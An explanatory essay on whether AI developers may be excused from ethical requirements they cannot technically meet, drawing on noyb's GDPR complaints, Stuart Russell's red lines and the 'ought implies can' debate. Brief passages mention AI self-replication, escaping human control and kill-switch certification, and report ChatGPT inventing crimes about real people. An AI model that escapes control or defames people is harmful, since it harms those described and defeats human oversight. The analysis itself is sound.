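# Whether ethical requirements should override technical feasibility in AI development

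## What is being asked when ethics and feasibility conflict?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes say they cannot meet a demand from lawmakers, regulators or members of the public, such as a demand for accurate statements about people or a reason for each automated decision. They may answer that nobody knows how to build this, or that it would cost too much. The developer can then change the system or hold it back until it meets the demand, or the people making the demand can reduce it to what the developer is able to build. Which of these should happen is an ethical question, but it mostly comes up in disputes over particular products.

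One of those disputes concerned a date of birth. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint against OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, on behalf of a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. ChatGPT kept getting his birthday wrong, and he asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could filter his name but this would block everything else about him too. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have mistakes corrected. A wrong birthday does little harm, but the next complaint, the subject of noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), concerned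 a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had wrongly described as the murderer of two of his own children.

Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, concluded that nobody may use a system to generate data about individuals if its results cannot be accurate: "The technology has to follow the legal requirements, not the other way around." OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) says people may ask for a correction, which the company will consider "based on applicable law and the technical capabilities of our models". The policy thus lets a model's limits count against a person's request, whereas de Graaf treats them as a reason not to use the model for this purpose.

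### Requirements, safeguards and red lines

De Graaf holds a legal version of what can be called the override view, which is that nobody should build or use a system that cannot meet an ethical requirement, even if no developer knows how to meet it. An ethical requirement is a condition that an AI system must meet on moral grounds, whether or not it is also a legal requirement. One example is accuracy about people, which the law also requires in this case.

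A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure meant to make a system meet a requirement, such as a filter or a human reviewer. A developer who shows that one safeguard will not work has not shown that the requirement cannot be met. For example, OpenAI could not edit a birthday inside its model, but it might still have been able to stop ChatGPT from giving out wrong birthdays by some other means.

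Some requirements are red lines, meaning uses or behaviours that a government or company rules out regardless of the benefits. A series on the OECD's AI policy site defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea partly to arms control, where the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines call for states to prohibit certain risks rather than just manage them. Accuracy does not easily fit this model because it comes in degrees. Getting a birthday wrong by a day, for example, is a less serious failure than inventing a murder.

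The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, separates unacceptable uses of AI from unacceptable behaviours. A red line on use limits what people may do with AI. The EU's AI Act, for example, restricts how they may use AI-based video surveillance. A red line on behaviour limits what the system itself may do, whether or not anyone asked for it. For instance, an AI agent must not spy on people through their webcams, even if that would help it carry out a legitimate request. Russell and his co-authors expect authorities to enforce limits on use mainly with penalties after the fact, and limits on behaviour partly with design rules that apply before release.

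Feasibility matters a great deal for the second kind of rule but hardly at all for the first. A police force can obey a ban on a form of surveillance by not carrying it out, which takes no engineering. To obey a ban on a behaviour, a developer has to know how to prevent the system from doing it, even in situations that nobody tested. The list by Russell and his co-authors includes self-replication, breaking into computer systems, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, and defaming real people. (The story about the Norwegian man would presumably breach the last.) They acknowledge concerns about whether compliance is technologically feasible. They also want red lines to be hard to comply with, well beyond what a simple output filter could achieve, partly to push safety engineering forward.

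Most middle-ranking AI powers that prohibit anything about general-purpose AI restrict how people use it, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The international debate, by contrast, is largely about capabilities, meaning what a model could do if asked, and about requiring developers to show before release that a model lacks a given dangerous one. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign urging governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, belongs mostly to that debate. Feasibility is therefore a much bigger problem for the campaigners' proposals than for most of the prohibitions these governments have adopted.

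### How developers train a language model

Most claims of infeasibility in this field rest on how large language models are made. These are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, and they are the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each model consists of a very large set of numbers, called "weights" or "parameters", and code that uses them to calculate which word is likely to come next.

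Developers begin with pre-training, in which a program feeds the model text and has it predict the next word. At first the guesses are close to random. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats the process with more text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". The next word might be "right", "around" or "back". The trained model assigns a probability to each, and the choice among them involves some randomness, which is why the same question can get different answers.

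When asked for someone's birthday, the model uses the same process to produce a likely-looking date. If the training text often mentioned the real date, the model will probably give that one. If the text seldom or never mentioned it, the model may give another date in equally confident wording. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen and Meyerdierks, 2026) describes this ability to generate new and possibly false content as an inherent feature of such models, not a bug.

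After pre-training comes post-training, in which developers steer the model towards behaviour they want. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* explains that developers showed the early ChatGPT answers that people had written, had people compare the model's own answers, and trained it towards the ones they preferred. This can make a behaviour much rarer, but developers are still adjusting weights rather than writing in a rule that forbids it, so the results tend to come as percentages. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which investigated ChatGPT with three provincial regulators and reported in 2026, that GPT-3.5 blocked private or sensitive information 98% of the time and GPT-4 100% of the time. These figures came from an internal evaluation that OpenAI did not corroborate.

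In ordinary software, a programmer can correct a wrong birthday by finding the record and changing it, but a language model contains no such record. OpenAI explained to the Canadian regulators that training repeatedly adjusts billions of weights, and that each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones, so the influence of any one piece of data spreads through the whole model. The company also has no index of which data changed which weights. The regulators accepted that it might be "difficult, or almost impossible" to guarantee that a known error would never come up again.

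OpenAI also states that its models keep no copies of the text they learn from. This claim needs some care, because the company also removes duplicates from its training data to reduce the risk of models repeating it, which suggests that they sometimes do.

The model is only one part of the product, though. Programmers also write ordinary code around it, such as filters that check questions and answers against a list of names, or a tool that searches the web. They can inspect and change that code line by line, so a safeguard may be quite easy to add there even when nobody can build it into the model's weights.

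### Five meanings of "infeasible"

When a developer says that a safeguard is infeasible, the word can mean at least five things.

- Logically impossible, because the demands contradict each other. If a tool for predicting crime catches 80% of reoffenders and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else in each of two groups, its warnings will be right 80% of the time in a group where half reoffend but only 50% of the time in a group where a fifth do, and no engineering can keep those error rates and also make the warnings equally reliable.
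- Impossible for this kind of system. A large language model answering from its weights cannot come with a guarantee that it will never produce a false birthday, whereas a database that returns only verified birthdays can.
- Not yet known how. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that making a trained model unlearn particular information is "not currently feasible", though research continues.
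- Too expensive. A developer could honour each request for erasure by training a new model without that person's data, but a single training run can occupy a supercomputer for months, by OpenAI's account.
- Impossible while competitors do not do it. OpenAI named "the competitive landscape" as one of two reasons for not disclosing how it assembled the training data for GPT-4 (the other was safety), although nothing technical stood in the way.

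These obstacles differ in how long they last. A contradiction is permanent, but a limit on language models applies only as long as the developer chooses to use one for the job. Research may find a missing method, costs may fall, and a rule that applies to every company removes the fear of losing ground to a rival.

It is often unclear whether a developer is facing an unsolved problem or an impossible one. Chatham House, a London research institute, describes explainable high-performance AI as an open research challenge and "perhaps even a mathematical impossibility". Only the first gives anyone a reason to wait. Claims of infeasibility can also become outdated, as Schrems's request shows. In 2024, according to noyb, OpenAI could not block his birthday without blocking everything about him. By 2026, the company was telling the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it could block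 a single detail about a public figure and leave the rest. At least for blocking, the limit had been in the tools OpenAI had at the time rather than in chatbots generally.

### What can follow from an unmet requirement

A developer or regulator who finds that a system does not meet a requirement can respond in several ways. The developer can redesign the system so that it complies. After the episode with the Norwegian man, OpenAI changed ChatGPT so that it searches the internet when someone asks who a person is, and noyb reports that the murder story then stopped appearing. Another response is to limit the system to tasks where its failures do not breach the requirement. noyb was willing to tolerate errors when a student uses ChatGPT for homework, but not when the subject is a real person. A blocklist also limits use, by excluding individual names.

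The developer can also delay release until a safeguard works, or withhold the system. Regulators can intervene, as the Italian data protection authority did in March 2023 when it temporarily restricted ChatGPT's processing of data. But withdrawal can come late. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* records that OpenAI has retired the early models whose training broke Canadian privacy laws, but newer models were already running ChatGPT by then.

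The remaining response is to weaken the requirement. A lawmaker can do this with a feasibility clause, such as "as far as technically feasible", that limits a duty to what developers can do. A company may try something similar by offering, in place of accuracy, a notice under the chat window that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

The override view rules out only weakening the ethical requirement. A developer can still redesign the system, narrow its use, wait or give up, so the view is much less drastic than a call to ban whatever falls short. It also does not require the impossible, since developers can always obey a rule such as "release this only if it is accurate" by not releasing the system. But when requirements contradict each other, withholding the system may not help, because the arithmetic of the crime-prediction example applies equally to a judge who makes the predictions unaided. Someone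 then has to decide which requirement to relax, whether or not AI is used.

Delay can mean that a developer keeps a system off the market until the safeguard is ready, which leaves the requirement intact. It can also mean that a regulator lets the system run while the developer works on the safeguard, which suspends the requirement for the people affected in the meantime. The Canadian settlement included the second kind of delay. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists improvements that OpenAI promised to make within three or six months, while ChatGPT remained in use.

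People can also disagree about whether a fix meets a requirement or weakens it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted that web search and blocking, along with OpenAI's other measures, give people an adequate way to correct what ChatGPT produces about them. noyb rejects that kind of reasoning under European law, arguing that the GDPR covers false data inside a system as much as the data users see, so hiding an error does not correct it. A filter that reliably hides the error may well satisfy the requirement if its purpose is to protect a person's reputation. But if the requirement gives people a claim over whatever a company holds about them, the filter falls short, and a regulator who accepts it has weakened the requirement.

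## Why might an unmet requirement be a reason not to build?

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the World Economic Forum's article on red lines, has argued for a form of the override view since at least 2023. His case rests on a distinction between making AI safe and making safe AI. In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell argued that most people in the field take AI systems as given and then try to make them safe, which leaves them no better off than if they had to make the contents of an alien spaceship harmless. He wants developers to build systems from parts they understand, so that they can analyse the whole design as engineers analyse a nuclear plant.

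According to Russell, companies say they cannot comply with any rule that requires a high-confidence statement about safety, and that if governments insist on one, China will take over the world. He answers that the companies caused this problem themselves by choosing a technology about which nobody can make such statements. He compares them to an aviation industry that breeds giant birds instead of building aeroplanes. The breeders cannot give the regulator proof that the birds are safe, because in tests the birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean, but few people would conclude that the regulator should lower the standard.

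The comparison works partly because aeroplanes exist, whereas AI has no equally capable alternative to the large language model. Russell's candidate is a system designed to be unsure what people want, so that it defers to them and lets them switch it off. He conceded in the same talk that it was some distance from replacing ChatGPT. He was more hopeful about "formal oracles", which would only choose the next valid step in a mathematical derivation, and which he thought would be reasonably easy to prove safe and still very valuable. A developer who took his advice would have to offer something much narrower than a chatbot or wait for an unknown number of years. Russell accepts this, and according to The Verge Today he told reporters in 2025 that companies can comply by not building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every relevant respect, until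 they know how to make it safe.

### Who has to prove what

Russell also pointed out to a US Senate subcommittee, in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), that the rules for aviation, medicines and nuclear power put the burden of proof on the provider, who must show that a product meets set safety criteria before selling it. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote.

The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a system is safe. Suppose neither the developer nor the regulator can tell whether a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The model goes on sale if the regulator has to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove it safe. The main reason for putting the burden on developers is that they have the model, the test results and the money to find out more. Roeland Decorte, who runs a health AI start-up, objected in 2023 that regulators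 will never have the expertise to know what is inside an algorithm. His objection seems to favour Russell's arrangement, under which the developer has to explain the system, though the regulator still needs staff who can judge the explanation.

Some critics say that this amounts to banning AI, since nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like. Russell agrees that nobody can prove a system safe in general. China Daily quotes him as saying that general-purpose AI can go wrong in too many ways to define "safe" easily, but that people can write down some things they definitely do not want. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, from December 2023, lists a few of these. The list is mostly the same as the one in the later World Economic Forum article, but it also includes disclosing classified information. Russell wants developers to prove that their systems will not do these things, and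 he calls these requirements necessary but not sufficient for safety.

A short list of requirements gives developers a definite target, but they cannot guarantee that a language model trained in the usual way will meet any of them. So the critics are roughly right about the rule's effect on present chatbots. They disagree with Russell about whether that effect counts against the rule.

At a London technology festival in September 2023, Russell also suggested that any system that breaks a red line should immediately leave the market and that its developer should pay a fine of 10% of annual revenue, as Taylor reported in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (2023). Applied strictly, this rule would have removed ChatGPT at once. Russell's own testimony that July mentions that ChatGPT had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and falsely described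 an Australian mayor as convicted of bribery. Removing a system afterwards is also useless against a harm that nobody survives, so protection against the gravest items on the list depends almost entirely on approval before release.

### A limit for extinction risk

Russell has since suggested that the standard should vary with the harm. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) summarises an online session in January 2026 in which he said impersonating a human might be acceptable once a month. He mentioned a 20% probability of human extinction and put the acceptable limit at perhaps one chance in 100 million per year.

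The limit is strict but still allows some risk. With about eight billion people alive, one chance in 100 million a year means an average of 80 deaths a year, not counting people who would never be born. A 20% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 2.2% a year, or roughly two million times the limit.

No developer can measure either number. Russell conceded in his 2023 testimony that nobody could write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk. Sebastian Benthall makes a related complaint in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026). He uses a formula in which risk is the hazard multiplied by what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. The exposure here could be every human life, but people who warn of extinction often name the hazard imprecisely, as just "AI".

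The vagueness Benthall complains of would be a serious problem for a regulator who had to prove the danger, but if developers have to prove safety, it counts against them. Somebody must still decide which developers have to do so, because nobody has calculated the extinction risk from a spam filter either, and withdrawing spam filters would be absurd. A workable rule has to identify the dangerous systems and set tests that an inspector can carry out. Ro Khanna (2026), a US congressman, has proposed something closer to this. Developers would need a certificate of containment before release, covering kill switches and human permission for rewriting, and would face criminal penalties for releasing a model without one. An inspector can check whether a kill switch works in a test, although passing the test would not show that the risk is below one in 100 million.

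### People who never agreed to the risk

Another argument for the override view is that people have a right not to be put in serious danger without their agreement. Developers of advanced AI may be endangering everyone, including people who have never used it, and most people have neither agreed to this nor received a share of the profits. The developers should therefore stop until they can remove the danger. Russell has compared technology executives to people playing "Russian roulette" (Bove, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, 2026). A departing Anthropic employee accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*).

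A rule against endangering people without their agreement would forbid driving if taken literally, because every driver puts pedestrians at some risk. Most societies allow driving because the risk to each person is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and injured people can claim compensation. So the rights argument needs a threshold of acceptable risk, and whether advanced AI exceeds it depends on risk estimates that experts dispute.

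Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the benefits justify some harm (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, October 2026). People without shares in OpenAI can gain from its products, and Russell himself thinks safe general-purpose AI could raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living. But these benefits don't replace consent. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would probably help, and a chief executive likewise has no authority to accept a risk on behalf of eight billion people. The nearest thing to consent on that scale is a decision by elected governments, which could permit or forbid the risk.

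The law can also protect bystanders without banning dangerous work. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of someone blasting with dynamite, who must compensate a neighbour hit by rubble even after taking reasonable precautions. Lawyers call this strict liability, and it applies to activities that courts consider "abnormally dangerous". Weil wants AI developers to pay for the harm they cause in much the same way. This might work well enough for a man whom a chatbot falsely calls a murderer, since the company can correct the story and pay damages. It cannot work if nobody is left to sue, and it works badly if the damages exceed what the company owns. The rights argument therefore supports withholding a system when no later payment could make up for the harm, but for lesser harms it may only support a duty to pay.

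### What happens if inability is an excuse

If developers are excused from requirements they can't meet, a company has an incentive not to look for a safeguard, because finding one would end its excuse and require it to pay for using the safeguard. Russell expects strict rules to reverse this incentive. He wrote in his 2023 testimony that such rules would make developers do more research on predictable and controllable systems, and he told the London audience that a large fine "puts the existential risk on the company".

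This argument applies more widely than the one from rights, because it covers any requirement that effort might help to meet, including accurate birthdays. It doesn't apply where effort cannot help, as with contradictory measures of fairness, which no fine will make compatible. Even where research could succeed, a company might find it cheaper to lobby against the rule, move abroad or avoid looking for violations. Russell has suggested requiring a built-in detector that developers cannot remove, which would address the failure to look for violations if somebody could build it.

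Competition makes it harder to decide not to build. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell told the journalist Damian Whitworth about the head of a large AI company who was frightened of what a machine might do but could not slow down because rivals would overtake the company. A national rule would remove that pressure between companies at home but not between countries. Alex Younger, a former head of Britain's intelligence service MI6, warned at the London festival that excessive regulation could leave the country dependent on China for basic goods and services. Russell proposed that governments around the world set the red lines, which would address Younger's concern only if China took part.

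David van Weel of NATO raised a different worry there, that rules based on today's AI would be obsolete within two years. This is more of a problem for rules about particular techniques than for Russell's red lines. A ban on systems that copy themselves without permission, for example, applies however developers build them.

### Suleyman's version

The AI chief of at least one leading developer now openly states the override view. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Axios on 30 November 2026 that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). Aligning a system means making it reliably pursue what people intend. International Business Times' *If AI cannot be aligned with humans, companies should stop building it* (2026) notes that his call followed statements by OpenAI and Anthropic on safety and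 human oversight. On the day of the interview, Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted AI companies to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

Suleyman's remark is more interesting as a concession than as an argument, because developers who cannot meet a requirement often ask for a weaker one. Here a senior executive accepts that the project should not go ahead. He had made a similar statement a year earlier in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025), where he promised not to continue developing a system with "the potential to run away from us" and called this a novel position in the industry.

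The difference between the two wordings matters for language models because developers learn much of what a model will do by training and testing it, so they often cannot know beforehand whether they can align it. A promise not to continue is easier to keep, because a developer can stop when the tests go badly. Russell's principle applies later still, before anyone deploys or sells a system. That may be too late for a system that could escape human control while still inside the company that made it. Both men's rules depend heavily on who judges the tests, because a developer with billions of dollars invested in a model has a strong motive to find that it is aligned.

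### Aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants

Russell often compares AI with other dangerous industries. In the 2026 session he said it "wouldn't go down too well" if the makers of nuclear power stations, medicines, buildings or aeroplanes argued that they didn't know how to comply with requirements.

AI differs from older industries, though. Investigators can count plane crashes per million flights, and engineers have decades of failures to learn from. A general-purpose chatbot has no single job and therefore no single kind of failure to count. Malicious users also search for its weak points, a problem engineers do not face when they design a building to withstand earthquakes. And the older industries do not promise perfection. Regulators approve some medicines with side effects that occasionally kill patients, because the benefits are greater.

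People also flew aeroplanes for more than twenty years before the United States began to certify them, and engineers learned much of what they know about safety from crashes. Those early aircraft mostly endangered the people who chose to fly in them, and a crash left plenty of others to learn from it. An AI developer could ask for the same freedom, but trial and error is a much better method for a chatbot that gets birthdays wrong than for one that might help somebody start a pandemic.

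Medicines fit Russell's rule about approval better than they fit his preference for safety by construction. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown how often the drugs help or do harm. A developer might reasonably ask a regulator to judge an opaque model by its test results in the same way. But future patients tend to resemble the patients in a trial, while people use chatbots in ways no tester has tried. Tests can give good evidence that a common error has become rare, but much weaker evidence that a disaster is nearly impossible.

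Russell replies that the lack of measurements and experience is exactly what is wrong with the technology. According to Stellar Moments, he suggested that training a "giant black box" may itself not be feasible, because it does not support the safety guarantees that people require. He is calling the product infeasible, whereas developers usually say this of the safeguard. This is a good answer to anyone who wants AI to be exempt from the standards of other industries, but it leaves open what evidence should be enough for a regulator, which the older industries took decades to work out.

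He also denies that strict approval must make a country lose its lead. His example is the Boeing 737 Max, an airliner whose two crashes killed 346 people. According to the session's summary, Boeing bypassed certification to rush the plane to market, which cost about $80 billion and gave Airbus the lead for years. In fact, the US regulator had certified the plane, but it left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. So the case supports strict approval only if the regulator can check a developer's claims for itself. In AI, that would require expertise that is now mostly inside the companies.

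### Which requirements justify withholding a system?

The case for withholding a system is strongest when the harm would be grave and irreversible. Waiting because of a danger that turns out to be imaginary delays the benefits by some years, but going ahead when the danger is real may leave nobody alive to benefit. Delay also harms people, such as patients who die of a disease that AI would have helped to cure, and Russell puts the value of a respectable living standard for everyone at about $14 quadrillion. These losses would have to be very large to outweigh even a small chance of extinction, though they could easily outweigh a minor harm, such as a system getting a few people's birthdays wrong.

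Defamation is a harder case. Russell puts it on the same list as self-replication, and it can ruin the life of someone who never agreed to the risk. But a company can partly repair the damage, and can stop a chatbot from answering questions about private individuals without withdrawing the whole system. Russell later held that tolerance should depend on the harm, and by that standard a low error rate with quick correction and compensation might be acceptable. His 2023 proposal to remove the system immediately looks too severe for defamation, though not for a system that advises terrorists on biological weapons.

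Many other ethical aims, such as fairness and explainability, come in degrees, so somebody has to set a minimum for a particular use before deciding whether to withhold a system. That minimum should depend on what an error would do to the person affected. For example, a court should not use a parole tool that gives no reasons, though people can reasonably use a film recommender without them.

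## Does "ought implies can" excuse developers?

The maker of a parole tool that gives no reasons might reply that nobody knows how to make it give them, and that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Philosophers call the principle behind this reply "ought implies can". The argument has three steps:

1. No one has a duty to do what they cannot do.
2. Developers cannot build the safeguard.
3. So developers have no duty to build the safeguard.

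If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. But developers usually want to conclude further that they may release the system without the safeguard, and the argument doesn't support that. A surgeon who has no sterile instruments and can't get any has no duty to operate with sterile ones, but that doesn't permit her to operate with dirty ones.

### Versions of the principle

The principle is usually attributed to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1793 that if the moral law commands us to become better people, we must be capable of it. *Does ought imply can?* (Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa, 2017) acknowledges that scholars dispute how firmly Kant held the general principle.

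Modern versions of the principle differ mainly over what "can" covers. In *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, Vranas (2007) defends the version that a person who has an obligation at a given time to do something has both the ability and the opportunity at that time to do it. He argues that an obligation to act gives a person a reason to act, that people have reasons only for actions open to them, and that an action is open to someone only if they can do it. He expects critics to attack the second claim.

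Vranas counts knowledge as part of ability. Someone who doesn't know how to play chess can't play it, even if her hands might by luck move the pieces according to the rules. A developer is therefore unable to build a safeguard that nobody has discovered, even though some sequence of keystrokes would produce it. But in Vranas's sense a person can do something even if she would die doing it, so a developer can honour erasure requests if it could do so by retraining its model every month, even at ruinous expense. The developer may have a good objection to the expense, but it can't base that objection on "ought implies can".

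Ishtiyaque Haji's moderate version, which *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* quotes, excuses more failures because it also requires that the person be psychologically able to act. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks the link between "ought" and "can" is much looser. He thinks someone who says "you ought to" merely suggests that you can, much as someone who says that some guests have left suggests that others are still there. *‘Ought Implies Can’* objects that a speaker can normally cancel a suggestion of this kind ("in fact, they have all left"), but cannot so easily say "you ought to, though you can't". Bradley (2024) holds that the principle is true in some contexts and false in others.

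If Sinnott-Armstrong is right, the developers' first premise is false as a general principle. But critics don't need to settle that question, because their most common reply accepts the premise.

### A duty with a condition in it

The reply is that developers are required not to deploy the system without the safeguard, rather than to provide the safeguard unconditionally. If nobody can build the safeguard, it follows that they must not deploy the system.

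Let D stand for "the developer deploys the system" and S for "the system has the safeguard". D → S means "if D, then S", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ◇ means "it is possible that". O before a statement means the developer has a duty to make it true.

1. O(D → S). The developer has a duty to make sure that if it deploys the system, the system has the safeguard.
2. ¬◇(D ∧ S). The developer cannot deploy the system with the safeguard.
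3. Only three situations make D → S true: the developer deploys with the safeguard (D ∧ S), or doesn't deploy although the safeguard exists (¬D ∧ S), or doesn't deploy and has no safeguard (¬D ∧ ¬S).
4. Step 2 rules out D ∧ S, and the developer does not deploy in either of the other situations. So D → S can be true only if ¬D is true.
5. If someone can fulfil a duty only by doing a certain thing, they have a duty to do that thing.
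6. Therefore O(¬D). The developer has a duty not to deploy.

This result is compatible with "ought implies can", since any developer can choose not to deploy. It holds only while step 2 is true, so a developer who finds a way to build the safeguard may then deploy.

Logicians have argued over principles like the one in step 5. A well-known puzzle is that if you ought to post a letter, you ought to post it or burn it, because posting it makes "I post it or burn it" true. That sounds absurd because burning the letter has nothing to do with the original duty. Not deploying is different because it is the developer's only way to comply.

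The position of the O also matters. If the duty were D → O(S), a developer would acquire a duty to have the safeguard once it deployed. If it then deployed a system that nobody can make safe, the duty would disappear under "ought implies can", because the developer couldn't fulfil it. People who draft rules should therefore prefer "do not deploy unless the system has the safeguard" to "anyone who deploys must provide the safeguard".

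A developer who still wants to release the system has to dispute step 1. It could argue that the safeguard is not morally necessary, or that something else matters more. But the difficulty of building a safeguard is not evidence for either claim. For instance, nobody can guarantee that a language model will never invent a crime, but that doesn't make the invented crimes less harmful.

### When holding back does harm or is no longer possible

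The surgeon's choice is harder if her patient will bleed to death within the hour. She may then have both a duty to operate (O(D)) and a duty not to operate with dirty instruments. When she has no others, the second duty means she ought not to operate (O(¬D)). Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*, held that no ethical theory should leave a person unable to do everything she ought. One way to meet this requirement is to treat each duty as provisional, meaning that there is some reason to follow it but the other duty may outweigh it. The surgeon can obey either duty on its own, and her final duty is to follow the one that matters more, which most people would say is the duty to operate.

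A clinic without a doctor might be in a similar position if it had a diagnostic model that catches cancers but cannot explain its answers. The conditional duty would then be one consideration to weigh against the benefits lost by delay. But this conflict arises only when somebody has a duty to deploy, and a company has no duty to offer most of the products it sells. For example, a company wrongs nobody by withholding a chatbot that gossips about people's neighbours, even though people might enjoy it.

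A developer can no longer choose not to deploy a system already in use, but if it runs the model on its own computers, it can shut the model down, so the derivation still works with "keep running" in place of "deploy". Sudden withdrawal may hurt people who depend on the system, such as a blind user who relies on it to describe her post, and this can justify phasing it out. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot recall the copies others have downloaded, and so has no duty to recall them. The duty not to deploy can then protect people only if it applies before publication.

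There are also duties that no single developer can fulfil. *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) gives the example of a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. One person cannot pick them all, but a fruit-pickers' union can, because it has a way of making decisions and coordinating its members. A crowd of strangers who live nearby does not count as an agent, so it cannot have the duty.

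Suppose the requirement is that people should be able to tell whether a picture came from an AI system. One company can avoid adding to the confusion by labelling its pictures or making none, but it can't meet the requirement alone if its rivals publish unlabelled ones. If the companies have no joint way of making decisions, then on Lawford-Smith's account they are as uncoordinated as the vineyard's neighbours. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, warns against stopping there, because many important political questions are about whether a disunited collection of people could become a group that can act. A government could force the companies to adopt one labelling standard, and each company could support such a law. So the duty falls partly on governments, and each company keeps a smaller duty to label its own pictures and not obstruct the standard.

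### Inability that is the developer's own fault

Stuart Russell blames AI companies for their own inability to comply with ethical requirements, because they chose a technology about which nobody can give firm guarantees. If he is right, that inability seems too easy an excuse.

Sinnott-Armstrong first challenged "ought implies can" in 1984 with cases of self-inflicted inability, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (2016). In one case, Adams promises to meet Brown at six o'clock but goes to a cinema more than an hour away. If Adams calls from there at six, Brown can naturally say that Adams ought to be at the meeting place now, although both know that he cannot be.

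Three decades later he and three colleagues tested whether other people agree. In *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (Chituc, Henne and colleagues, 2016), participants (79 of them, according to The Duke Chronicle) read two stories in which Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one, Adams leaves at 11:30 and his car breaks down. In the other, he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45. Participants then rated from −50 to 50 how far they agreed that at 11:45 it was still true that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. When the car had broken down, 68% disagreed, but when Adams had stayed at home on purpose, 60% agreed.

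A second experiment, with 195 participants, used only a story about a breakdown. People's ratings of whether Adams ought to keep his promise rose with their ratings of how much he was to blame, but were not significantly linked to their ratings of whether he could keep it. The result was the same when the researchers excluded 29 people who had apparently misread the story and thought he could. In a third experiment, the pattern appeared for moral duties but not for what someone ought to do to satisfy a desire. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, concluded that philosophers should stop taking the principle for granted.

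In one of eight experiments in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015), 80% of participants said that a man was obliged to collect a friend from the airport even though a serious car accident, not described as his fault, had left him physically unable to do so. But this result depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Kurthy and colleagues asked participants to choose between "obligated, even if he is not able" and "not obligated, because he is not able", 88% chose the second.

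The result about Adams also weakened when a researcher asked a clearer question. Yishai Cohen's *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* describes a study by Michael Hannon in which 70% of participants agreed that Adams, having stayed at home, still ought to meet Brown. Hannon then asked these people what they meant, and 58% chose the answer that Adams ought to have met Brown and should have left earlier. That leaves at most 29% of all participants who clearly thought Adams still had a duty to do the impossible. The surveys are therefore weak evidence against the principle, and better evidence that people don't excuse someone just because he has made himself unable to keep a promise.

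Vranas can explain that reaction without giving up the principle. He holds that the original duty expires when the person can no longer fulfil it, and that new duties normally replace it. A man who boards a plane to Seattle half an hour before his wedding in Boston no longer has a duty to attend, but he owes the bride at least an apology. In another of Vranas's examples, someone loses a friend's rare book abroad but can still buy the only other copy. The borrower plainly ought to buy it, and it would be odd to say that he also still ought to return the lost one.

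A company might promise regulators that it will erase people's data on request, then train a model in a way that makes erasure impossible. Sinnott-Armstrong could say that the company still ought to erase the data. Vranas would say that this duty ended when the model was trained, and that the company now has duties it can fulfil, such as blocking the data, paying compensation or retiring the model. On either view, the company still has obligations because of its promise.

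Southwood suggests a way to keep what is attractive in both views. An "ought" that requires something infeasible is useless to people deciding what to do, but it can be appropriate when they are holding someone to account. A regulator could therefore condemn the company for failing to erase the data while ordering it to do only what it now can.

Fault still has to be shown. A company that chose not to keep proper records when it could have is like the Adams who stayed at home. A company that tried every known method is like the Adams whose car broke down, whom most participants excused.

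### Unable, unlikely or unwilling

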